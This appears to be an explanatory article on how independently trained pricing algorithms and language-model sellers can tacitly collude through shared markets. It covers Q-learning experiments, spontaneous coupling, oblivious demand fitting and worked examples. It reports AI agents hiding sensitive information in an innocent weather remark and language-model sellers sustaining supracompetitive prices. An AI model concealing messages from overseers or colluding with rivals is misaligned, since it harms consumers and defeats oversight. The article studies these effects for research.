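# Implicit coordination between independently trained machine-learning systems through shared environments

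## What it means for separate learning systems to coordinate without communicating

Machine-learning systems that different organisations trained separately can still end up coordinating, because each one affects a market, road network or audience that the others learn from. Pricing is the most studied case. Suppose two companies sell similar headphones on the same website, and each sets its prices with a program that tries different prices, records the profits and shifts towards the most profitable ones. The programs have no link to each other and the companies have never spoken. But when one program cuts its price, some customers switch, and the other program records a lower profit, which changes what it charges next week. It doesn't need to look up the rival's price, because its own sales figures already reflect it.

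Suppose that after some months both programs charge well above what competition would normally allow, and stay there. If two sales managers had agreed to do this, it would be a cartel, but in this case no one made any agreement.

Coupling means that one system's outputs alter the shared environment and so change what another system does or learns. Implicit coordination is a kind of coupling that makes the systems' choices fit together as if they had agreed, though they exchange no messages.

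Coupled systems often don't coordinate, and systems can be coupled without learning. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, who each listed a new copy of an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, these changes raised both prices by about 27% per cycle. The book reached $23.7 million before somebody noticed and profnath's price dropped to about $106. The two pricing rules were tightly coupled, but no two sellers would have agreed on a price at which nobody buys.

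*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a mathematical form for coupling. A prediction is "performative" when it can change the thing it predicts. Each system *i* deploys a model θᵢ, and its next batch of data comes from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on every deployed model, including its own. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of navigation apps, whose recommended routes jointly shape the commute times that each app then tries to predict.

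Their theorem concerns learners that do about as well, in hindsight, as the best single fixed model would have done on the same data. If every system learns this way, their joint play is stable in the sense that, averaged over its history, no system could have cut its error by much by switching alone to another fixed model. This holds however strongly the systems influence one another. The stability applies to a distribution over combinations of models, and the systems' models can be correlated in that distribution because they share a history, even if they exchange no messages. The theorem doesn't establish whether the correlated choices resemble the terms of an agreement.

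### What does not count

Several other arrangements can produce the same pattern of prices. *AI and collusion* (2026), an overview from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, begins with agreements that software merely carries out. In a 2016 case, the coordination happened between people: two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to keep to the agreement.

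A shared vendor is a different case because information travels between rival firms through the vendor and needn't pass through the market. The firms give private data to one company, whose software advises all of them. Critics said the rent-setting program RealPage worked this way, and Rico (2025) reported that it drew on landlords' confidential data.

Hidden messages are still communication. The CMA mentions an experiment in which AI agents, instructed not to share sensitive information, learned to conceal it in an innocent-looking remark about the weather. The line between a message and an ordinary market action is not perfectly sharp, because rivals can see a public price and a program could in principle hide a code in the pennies. A reasonable test is to treat a price as a message if it matters because the rival can decode it, and as an ordinary action if it matters because it moves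 customers and profits.

Finally, two systems can move together when neither responds to the other. If the wholesale cost of petrol jumps overnight, two filling stations will both raise their prices in the morning, even if neither knows the other exists. The common cause may be a cost shock, a shared data feed or a shared origin of the models themselves. This is the most ordinary alternative explanation for apparent coupling, and a chart of two prices rising together cannot rule it out.

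### Loops that run through the world

Software engineers worried about coupling before it became a topic in the economics of pricing programs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) lists feedback loops among the maintenance costs that build up once a learning system is in use. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will later train on. For example, a recommender only gets clicks on things it chose to show. The team that owns the model can at least see this problem, and Sculley and colleagues mention partial remedies, such as adding some randomness to the model's choices or shielding part of the data from its influence.

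A hidden feedback loop is one in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world, with no data connection between them. For example, one system may pick the products to show on a web page while another picks the related reviews. If the product picker improves, users click more or less on the reviews. The review picker learns from those clicks and changes its behaviour, which changes how users treat the products. The two systems can also belong to different organisations, such as two investment companies that each use their own model to predict the stock market. An improvement or a bug in one model changes what that company bids and buys, which changes the market data that reach the other company.

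The stock example is the purer of the two because a single firm could own both parts of a web page and test them together. Two investment companies could not test their models together, and neither would find the other's model in its own code. Sculley and colleagues add that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when models update infrequently. They offer both examples as possibilities, without measurements. The paper shows that experienced engineers thought the problem real enough to plan for, but not how often it occurs.

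The phrase has since changed meaning. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) uses it for a single system that learns from its own output, such as a house-price model that trains on sales it helped to bring about. Sculley and colleagues would have called that a direct loop.

### Learning against a moving target

Most of the systems at issue are independent learners, which update only on their own observations and rewards and treat the other systems as part of their environment. This makes learning harder, because the environment changes as the other systems learn.

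In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several programs learn by trial and error in one environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If player A always plays rock, player B should learn to play paper every time. But A is also learning, and once it drifts away from rock, what B learned is wrong. Although the rules are the same, they seem to have changed from B's side, because the same move in the same situation now brings a different result. Researchers call this the moving target problem, a name that *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also uses.

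The usual mathematical guarantees assume that the environment doesn't change. Without that assumption, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners may fail to converge except in some special settings, although in practice they often do acceptably well. We therefore can't predict from theory alone where two pricing programs will end up, and have to run them to find out.

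The program that researchers have most often run is Q-learning, which dates from 1989 and was designed for one decision-maker in a stable world. It keeps a table with a row for every situation (a "state") and a column for every available action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total profit to come if the program takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards, with later profits counting for somewhat less. After each round the program corrects a single cell, the one for what it just did:

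new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next state, and "max" is the largest number in that state's row. The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much the future counts. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old estimate was 5.00, the round earned 0.30, and the largest entry in the next state's row is 5.20. The bracket is then 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04, and learning by such small steps is slow.

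A program that always took the action with the highest estimate would never test its low estimates, so it also has to experiment. The usual method is a crude one in which the program picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. In the pricing experiments in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), ε starts at 1, so that early prices are random, and decays towards zero. Each seller chooses among 15 prices, and in the basic set-up the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. This gives 225 states and 3,375 cells, each of which the program must visit many times.

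The table includes the rival's last price as part of the state, but it doesn't represent the rival as having aims of its own. The rival still affects every number in the table, because π depends on what it charged. While the rival is still experimenting, its random prices also add noise to the estimates.

### The standard market and its yardstick

Calvano and colleagues placed their programs in a simulated market that later studies have reused so often that its numbers are worth knowing. Buyers choose one of the products on offer or buy nothing. A cheaper product attracts more of them but never all, because the products differ somewhat and tastes vary. The share of buyers who choose product *i* follows the logit formula:

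qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here *p* is price, *a* is quality, μ measures how different the products seem to buyers, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. A seller's profit is its margin (price minus unit cost) times its share. The standard version has two identical sellers with *a* = 2, unit cost 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, or one-shot Nash equilibrium, neither seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, puts it at 1.4729. The monopoly price, 1.9250, is what a single owner of both products would charge. It is higher because a separate seller that cuts its price wins customers from its rival, while a common owner would only win them from itself. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot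 Collude* (2026) points out that the monopoly price is finite because buyers can choose to buy nothing, which limits joint profit. Any price above the competitive one is called supracompetitive.

At the competitive price each seller earns about 0.2229 per round, and at the monopoly price 0.3375, according to *Market Signal Injection* (2026). The collusion index places average profit on a scale between those two figures:

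Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If both sellers charge 1.70, the demand formula gives each a profit of 0.304. The index is then (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.3375 − 0.223), or about 0.71.

| Both sellers charge | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 6% | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 13% | 0.304 | 0.71 |
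| 1.925 (monopoly) | 27% | 0.337 | 1 |

The same formula shows why high prices need explaining. If both sellers charge 1.925 and one drops to 1.70, its profit immediately rises from 0.337 to 0.410, while the rival's falls to 0.220, slightly less than it would earn under competition. The formula also shows why each seller faces a moving target. A seller charging 1.70 earns 0.410 against a rival at the monopoly price, 0.304 against a rival that matches it, and 0.185 against a rival at the competitive price. A program that tested 1.70 in March and again in June could get very different results if its rival had changed its price in between.

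The index needs careful interpretation. Some papers compute it from prices instead of profits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) does this, and by that method the market at 1.70 scores 0.50 rather than 0.71. A small positive score can be an artifact of the price list. Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices don't include the exact competitive one, so two sellers who round up to the next listed price score about 0.12. A negative score can reflect fierce competition, but Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, notes that the index also turns negative when prices rise so far above the monopoly level that buyers leave. The competitive and monopoly prices also depend on the number of sellers. Lee calculates that with four sellers they are 1.33 and 2.05, so a price of 1.47, which is competitive between two sellers, is supracompetitive among four.

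### Four explanations for high prices

An index of 0.71 means that profits are high, but it doesn't identify the cause. Calvano and colleagues, whose programs settled above the competitive price in this market, attribute the high profits to a learned strategy in which each program keeps its price high while the other does, and cuts it for a time after the other undercuts. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) instead attributes them to correlated estimation errors, which it calls spontaneous coupling. The programs explore independently, but each one's payoff depends on what both of them do, so their mistaken estimates become correlated and repeatedly lead them back to the same actions.

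Sceptics suspect that the apparent collusion is an artefact of simulation. Lee's review of the dispute cites work in which programs seem to collude but have only explored too little to discover anything better.

The remaining possible explanation is common origin. Two programs that run the same algorithm, or were built from the same pretrained model, might choose matching prices because they are near-copies, without either having learned anything about the other. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) guards against this by redrawing opponents whenever the draw produces two copies of one policy or two policies that trained together.

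## The view that the systems learn to reward and punish each other

Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain through a reward-and-punishment strategy, in which they punish any rival that undercuts them. Calvano and colleagues, who take this definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, argue that simple pricing programs can learn such a strategy by trial and error, without exchanging messages or being instructed to cooperate.

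A high price needs this kind of support because undercutting pays at first. When both sellers in the standard market charge the monopoly price, the most profitable cut, to about 1.66, raises a seller's profit for that round from 0.3375 to 0.412. If the rival would then charge the competitive price for ever, the seller that cut would earn only 0.223 in every later round. With a discount factor δ, it does better to leave its price alone when

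0.3375 ≥ (1 − δ) × 0.412 + δ × 0.223

This holds when δ is above roughly 0.4. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so a much shorter and milder punishment would also be enough.

Prices can also be high by mistake, for example when a program has not discovered that a lower price would pay better. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to quickly replace such programs because they lose their owners money. But if each program already does about as well as it can against the other, neither owner gains by replacing only its own software, and the high prices can last.

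High prices alone don't show that the programs have learned to reward and punish each other. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs produced less than the competitive quantity, which raised the price. The effect was even larger among programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future rounds. Such programs can't punish rivals or be deterred by threats, so something else must have raised those prices.

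### Two programs in the standard market

Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how quickly random experimentation fades, using the 15 prices and one-round memory already described. They ran 1,000 sessions of each combination. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods.

The programs settled in nearly all sessions, but slowly. They took from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how much they experimented, and averaged 850,000 at the midpoint of the settings tested. At one price change a minute, 850,000 periods is about 19 months. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm, though Calvano and colleagues saw profits climb well before the programs settled.

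The collusion index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across the range of settings. Prices were almost always above the competitive level and rarely as high as the monopoly level. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the index averaged 0.85. The two programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of those sessions. In another 37%, each settled on a different constant price, and in the rest they cycled through a few prices.

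Calvano and colleagues then checked whether the programs were optimising. They switched off learning and calculated the best possible reply to each program's final policy. In about half the sessions of that closely studied setting, both programs were already playing the best reply along the path that prices actually took. On average, the programs there gave up 0.2% of their attainable profit, and the average loss didn't exceed 1.2% in any setting. This is good evidence that the programs hadn't simply failed to learn, at least by the end of training.

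The controls also support this view. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that the programs cared little about later rounds, the index fell to 0.16, of which rounding to a listed price can account for about 0.12. The index rose slightly as the discount factor fell further. The theory doesn't predict this rise, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Programs with no memory also ended up only a little above what rounding would produce. A reward-and-punishment strategy requires both memory and patience, and most of the extra profit disappeared when either was missing. Spontaneous coupling, the rival explanation based on linked estimation errors, requires no threats.

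The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Some of that drop may reflect poorer learning, because the table each program must fill grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues allowed more experimentation, the three-seller index rose to nearly 0.75. Early laboratory studies with human sellers found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four, although some later studies found more of it in the larger groups.

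### What happens after a price cut

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention by Calvano and colleagues. Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one to charge less for a single round, then let both follow their learned rules again.

The table covers the sessions in which both programs had settled at a price of 1.78. The researchers cut seller A's price. The prices are the averages that Calvano and colleagues report, and the profits are calculated from the demand formula.

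| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| 1 (A's price overridden) | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 | 0.255 |
| After 5 to 7 rounds, in most cases | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |

In round 1, A gains about 0.03 because it takes customers from B. In round 2, B cuts its price by 13%, and A's profit drops about 0.07 below its usual level. This loss is already larger than A's gain, and A loses more as its profit slowly recovers. Overall, a cut of this kind lowered A's discounted profit by 3 to 4%. Across all the starting prices and sizes of cut, more than 95% of cuts lost money.

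In round 2, A cut its price slightly further, to 1.55, instead of going back to 1.78, even though B's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues read this as A anticipating the punishment, since a program that expected B to stay at 1.78 would have had no reason to cut again.

Ordinary competition would produce some of B's response. A seller that considers only the current round also lowers its price when a rival does. By the demand formula, its best reply to 1.58 is about 1.52, so B's drop to 1.54 is no harsher than ordinary competition. But ordinary competition can't explain why B was charging 1.78 before, when the best one-round reply to a rival at 1.78 is about 1.61. B passed up the extra profit from undercutting A for as long as A did the same.

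The size of the cut made almost no difference. When the researchers moved A down by a single step on the price list, from 1.78 to 1.74, B still dropped by 13%, to about 1.54, which was below the best one-round reply of about 1.59. Both prices then fell well below 1.74. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point wouldn't overshoot like this. They also found that settings with harsher punishments had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

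This is strong evidence that the threat of lower prices keeps prices high, but it doesn't show that the programs retaliate the way a manager might. They seem to have learned one pair of high prices, or a short cycle of them, and to charge much less after almost any departure from it, even when both sellers depart at once. The size of the price cut varies from case to case with no clear pattern. The programs also very rarely learned rules that would be optimal in every situation, including those they seldom reach, so punishing isn't always in the punisher's interest. The punishment can still deter the other program, because that program's profit estimates already include the loss.

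The programs never learned to punish forever, which was the threat in the calculation above. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the random experiments during training. If the programs had punished forever, one would eventually have cut its price by chance, and both would have been stuck in a price war. Programs that could recover did better. In 92% of sessions, prices returned to their usual level from any starting point.

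The programs also learned strategies specific to their partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had trained with different opponents, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. As the new pairs kept learning, they recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time. The initial collapse is consistent with a strategy that depends on how a particular rival responds. It also means that a firm couldn't train a program in private and expect it to collude immediately in a real market.

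### Turn-taking, hidden rivals and random shocks

In real markets, two programs seldom change their prices at the same instant. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices. Their products were identical, so the cheaper seller won every customer. Each program saw only its rival's current price.

With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither seller could have gained by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of those runs, the sellers reached the highest possible joint profit. When Klein repeated the forced price cut in these 241 runs, prices spiralled down briefly and then jumped back to their old level. The seller that cut its price lost money overall.

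The result changed when Klein offered 25 prices. Almost no run ended in an equilibrium. The programs undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. The same program always made the jump, at its own expense and to the other's benefit. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark, but mutual deterrence between two well-optimised programs can't account for them, because one program could have done better. The reward-and-punishment view therefore explains Klein's simpler market much better than the one with 25 prices.

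Punishment also seems to require that each seller can see what its rivals did. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested this in a market where two sellers choose quantities and see only the resulting market price. That price equals a demand level, randomly 290 or 310, minus the total quantity. Suppose each seller has been producing the collusive quantity of 75 and the price comes out at 140. A seller that kept to 75 can't tell whether demand was low (290 − 150) or demand was high and its rival produced 95 (310 − 170).

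The programs still learned to earn profits well above the competitive level, though these profits shrank as the price became a less reliable sign of what the rival had done. A low price set off a price war that was harsh at first and then faded, whether the price had fallen because a rival overproduced or because demand happened to be low. Economic theory had predicted decades earlier that low demand alone could trigger price wars among rational colluding firms, and the programs produced them even though the theory was not built into them.

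Randomness in the standard market weakened collusion without ending it. When Calvano and colleagues let demand vary unpredictably from round to round, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with small shocks and 0.70 with larger ones. Giving one seller permanently lower costs never brought it below 0.71. A competitor that entered and left at random disrupted collusion most. The index dropped below 0.60, punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

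Calvano and colleagues did not test the harder case, in which each seller's costs fluctuate separately. A rival whose costs have temporarily fallen has an innocent reason to charge less, so a program that answers every price cut with a price war would start many pointless ones. This is a serious gap because real sellers face this sort of uncertainty all the time.

The same team has since acknowledged that not every high price in these simulations comes from learned threats. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic collusion* that learning programs sometimes reach prices above the competitive level even in markets designed to make collusion impossible, and they examine how the rate and manner of exploration contribute.

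### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs start with no prior knowledge, which is partly why they need so many rounds. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text and can start setting prices at once. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such models into the standard market. They have kept extending the work, most recently in August 2026.

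In the main experiment both sellers ran on GPT-4, and each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round each model received its unit cost, an upper limit on what customers would pay, and up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. Its only other memory was the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. Each model was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also a machine.

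Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One version (the profit prompt) repeated that profit was important and warned against "actions which undermine profitability". The other (the undercutting prompt) encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive level within the 300 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and average profit works out to a collusion index of about 0.55. The profit prompt led to markedly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Information probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies of the model whether pricing below the competitor would usually sell more, all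 of them said yes under either prompt.

In February 2026 they repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. The average price was 1.79, and the index calculated from average profit was about 0.43. Two sellers charging a steady 1.79 would have scored about 0.89, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers, runs or rounds. The newer model still overpriced, but its high prices led to profit less reliably than GPT-4's had. Both sellers used the same model in each of these experiments, while Lee studies markets that mix models.

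### Do the language models punish?

These experiments strengthen the case for algorithmic collusion mainly with evidence about speed, since 300 rounds is a realistic number. Their evidence about the mechanism is much weaker.

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the price records. After the first 100 rounds, a seller with the profit prompt tended to charge less when its rival had just charged less, and the change faded over several rounds. The response was weaker with the undercutting prompt. They describe this pattern as consistent with a reward-and-punishment strategy.

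But the response was small. When the rival's price was 0.20 lower, the seller's next price was about 0.02 lower with the profit prompt and less than 0.01 lower with the other prompt. In the Q-learning experiment, seller B lowered its price by 0.24 after a cut of that size. More importantly, a seller maximizing only its current-round profit would also lower its price in response to a rival's cut. Under the demand formula, its best reply falls by about 0.09 when the rival's price drops from 1.78 to 1.58. A positive link between one seller's price and the other's next price therefore doesn't distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. A forced price cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used would be a better test.

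The other evidence comes from the notes the models wrote to themselves. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Such sentences were more common under the profit prompt, which also produced the higher prices. To test whether the correlation was causal, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to an early round, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again.

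Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. When Fish and colleagues inserted sentences in favour of undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the notes in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. This shows that the content of a model's own plans affects the prices it sets.

The experiment by Fish and colleagues shows that a model acts on a sentence someone puts in its plans, but the model might do so because it is good at following instructions. The experiment does not by itself show that worry about price wars produced the high prices in the original runs, where only about one planning sentence in 370 mentioned price wars. A language model's stated reasons may not be the causes of its choices, and Fish and colleagues cite several studies of explanations that turned out to be unfaithful in this way.

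Fish and colleagues reply that the concern may be present without appearing in the text. The inserted sentences raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but only 0.020 under the profit prompt, and they take this as a sign that models with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. They may be right, but those models also charged more to begin with, which left less room for a further increase.

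A third prompt makes the link look even weaker. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that profit now is better than profit later, which should weaken any threat of future punishment. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, whereas in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, making the programs less patient removed most of the extra profit. The new instruction was vague, so the models may not have become much less patient. But their plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as before, and prices were no higher. Fish and colleagues suggest that the prompt's mention of the future may have led to more thought about price wars, which offset the effect of impatience.

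The threat of punishment also failed to protect sellers in mixed pairs. When one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, the undercutter charged less and earned more. The seller with the profit prompt set lower prices than when both sellers had that prompt, but not low enough to eliminate the undercutter's advantage.

Even if concern about price wars keeps these prices high, the models need not have learned it from each other. Business advice and economics papers are full of warnings about price wars, and two copies of GPT-4 would have learned from the same warnings in training. Fish and colleagues say that nobody can yet trace the tendency to particular training documents. The Q-learning programs had no such documents to learn from, so they learned anything they did about punishment in the market.

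## The view that linked estimation errors raise prices without any threats

Programs without memory, such as Waltman and Kaymak's, can settle on high prices even though they can't punish each other. One explanation is that each program wrongly estimates what a lower price would earn, and the other program's behaviour keeps it from correcting the error.

### One cycle of spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study this in a two-player game. Each player starts with $2 and decides whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, whether or not they contributed. With *g* = 1.8, two contributors get $3.60 each. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80, and the other ends up with $3.80, the original $2 plus half the pool. If neither contributes, both keep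 their $2.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player earns 20 cents more by keeping the money whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both contribute than if neither does. Contributing ("cooperating") corresponds to charging a high price, and keeping the money ("defecting") to charging a low one.

The players are Q-learning programs without memory, so each stores only two numbers, its estimates of what cooperating and defecting are worth. They choose at random in one round out of ten. As usual in Q-learning, they update only the estimate for the action they just took.

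The table follows two such programs through one cycle. Their learning rate is 0.05, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations. The simulated programs used a discount factor of 0.9, but the programs here give no weight to later rounds, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Round | A's action and payoff | B's action and payoff | A's estimates afterwards (cooperate / defect) | B's estimates afterwards (cooperate / defect) |
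|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3.50 / 3.49 | 3.50 / 3.45 |
| 1 | Defects at random, 3.80 | Cooperates, 1.80 | 3.50 / 3.51 | 3.42 / 3.45 |
| 2 | Defects, 2.00 | Defects, 2.00 | 3.50 / 3.43 | 3.42 / 3.38 |
| 3 | Cooperates, 3.60 | Cooperates, 3.60 | 3.51 / 3.43 | 3.42 / 3.38 |

In round 1, A tries defecting at random and does well enough that defecting becomes its preferred action. B cooperates in that round and does badly, so its estimate for cooperating drops below its estimate for defecting. Both therefore defect in round 2 and earn only $2. That lowers their estimates for defecting, and both return to cooperating in round 3.

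They return because their estimates for cooperating are out of date. After round 2, A's estimate is still 3.50, about what it earns when B cooperates too. Cooperating against a defecting B would have earned A 1.80, but A didn't cooperate in round 2, and by round 3 B was cooperating again. B did get a low payoff from cooperating in round 1, but a single result moves an estimate only a twentieth of the way toward that result.

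Both programs end up mistakenly comparing the payoff from mutual cooperation (3.60) with the payoff from mutual defection (2.00). But the choice in any round is between 3.60 for cooperating and 3.80 for defecting if the other program cooperates, or between 1.80 and 2.00 if it defects. Their errors match, a link that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling.

After round 3, the estimate for defecting can recover only when one program defects at random while the other cooperates. Each program does this about once in twenty rounds, and closing the gap takes several such rounds, so cooperation may last about a hundred rounds before the next lapse. Banchio and Mantegazza also derive a formula for a smoothed, continuous-time version in which both programs start with the same estimates. With *g* = 1.8 and one random round in ten, the formula implies that cooperation has the higher estimate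 about 99% of the time.

More experimentation ends the cycle. In the same smoothed version, cooperation can't last if the share of random rounds exceeds

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The threshold is about two-thirds for *g* = 1.8, far above the 10% or less that researchers normally use. It is about 18% for *g* = 1.2, where cooperation is less rewarding. Below the threshold, cooperation is possible but not certain, because some starting estimates still lead both programs to defect permanently.

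### Why equal learning rates remove the effect

In this example, a program that prefers cooperation updates its estimate for cooperating 19 times as often as its estimate for defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the coupling to this imbalance.

Suppose each program could work out after every round what the action it didn't take would have earned, and corrected both estimates. In round 2, A would then have lowered its estimate for cooperating as well, because cooperating would have earned only 1.80. Defecting always earns 0.20 more than cooperating, so the gap between the two estimates would move towards 0.20 every round, no matter what the other program did. Both programs would learn to defect and keep defecting.

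Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in any game where one action is always best, a program learns to take that action if it updates all its actions at the same rate and every player keeps trying every action now and then. This holds whatever algorithms its opponents use. They extend the result to many pricing games in which no single price is always best.

In a small example market, two firms with no costs can each charge $0.50 or $2, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. They earn $1 each if both charge $2 and $0.625 each if both charge $0.50. If only one charges $0.50, it earns $1.25 and the other earns nothing. Firms that update only their estimate for the price they just charged can settle at $2. If they update their estimates for both prices, they always end at $0.50. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already found the same contrast in simulations with 100 prices, and the theory explains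 their result.

The remedy requires a seller to calculate what another price would have earned, but the seller may not know what its rival charged or how buyers would have responded. It could instead try every price equally often, which would mean charging bad prices most of the time.

Spontaneous coupling is also far from inevitable. It probably explains little of the high profit in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, because most of that profit disappeared when the programs had no memory.

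Owners wouldn't necessarily earn more by replacing programs that make this sort of mistake. If A's owner switched to a program that always defects, B would soon learn to defect as well, and A's earnings would fall from about 3.5 to about 2.1 per round. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) studies owners who choose how much their programs experiment, and proves that in every equilibrium both owners earn more than they would from permanent defection.

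In Conjeaud's simulations, the program that experiments more gets to defect more often while the other is still cooperating. Owners therefore choose more experimentation than would be best for them jointly, which weakens cooperation but doesn't end it. These results assume a constant rate of experimentation. Conjeaud cites two 2024 papers in which random experimentation fades away and only defection survives in the long run.

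### A seller that leaves out its rival

Estimation errors can also raise prices when sellers use ordinary statistics instead of trial and error. An oblivious seller fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, leaving out its rival's price. It then charges the best price according to the fitted curve, adds the result to its data and refits the curve.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and each faces the demand

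d = 2.5 − p + 0.4q

where *p* is its own price and *q* is its rival's. The numbers come from Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. The oblivious seller fits the simpler line d = A − Bp. Its predicted revenue is p(A − Bp), which is highest at p = A/(2B).

The values it finds for A and B depend on how the rival's price moved in the past. Let *r* be the slope of the rival's price on the seller's own. If *r* is 0.5, for example, the rival's price was on average 5 cents higher when the seller's own was 10 cents higher. Writing p̄ and q̄ for the two average prices, the rival's price was, apart from noise,

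q = q̄ + r(p − p̄)

Putting this into the true demand gives

d = (2.5 + 0.4q̄ − 0.4r·p̄) − (1 − 0.4r)p

The first bracket is the seller's estimate of A, and 1 − 0.4r is its estimate of B. The estimated price slope is therefore −1 + 0.4r, whereas the true slope is −1. If *r* is positive, the seller's price increases tended to coincide with its rival's, so it lost fewer customers than it would have by raising its price alone. The seller attributes the change in its sales entirely to its own price and concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are.

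If the two sellers are alike and their prices have settled, then p, p̄ and q̄ are all equal. Substituting A and B into p = A/(2B) gives

2(1 − 0.4r)p = 2.5 + 0.4p − 0.4rp

and collecting the terms in p gives

p = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

| r | Estimated price slope | Price where both settle | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 (competitive) | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 (joint monopoly) | 2.60 |

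Leaving out the rival's price does no harm in the top row, where it is unrelated to the seller's own. Its average effect becomes part of A, and the estimated slope is correct. In the bottom row, the data show only what happens when both prices change together. A single owner of both products would use that information to set prices, so the sellers arrive at the price such an owner would charge.

The fitted curve also keeps the sellers from finding the mistake. When both sellers charge 2.08, one of them could raise its revenue from 2.60 to 2.78 by cutting its price to 1.67. But its own curve predicts that revenue would fall to 2.50, so it doesn't cut the price.

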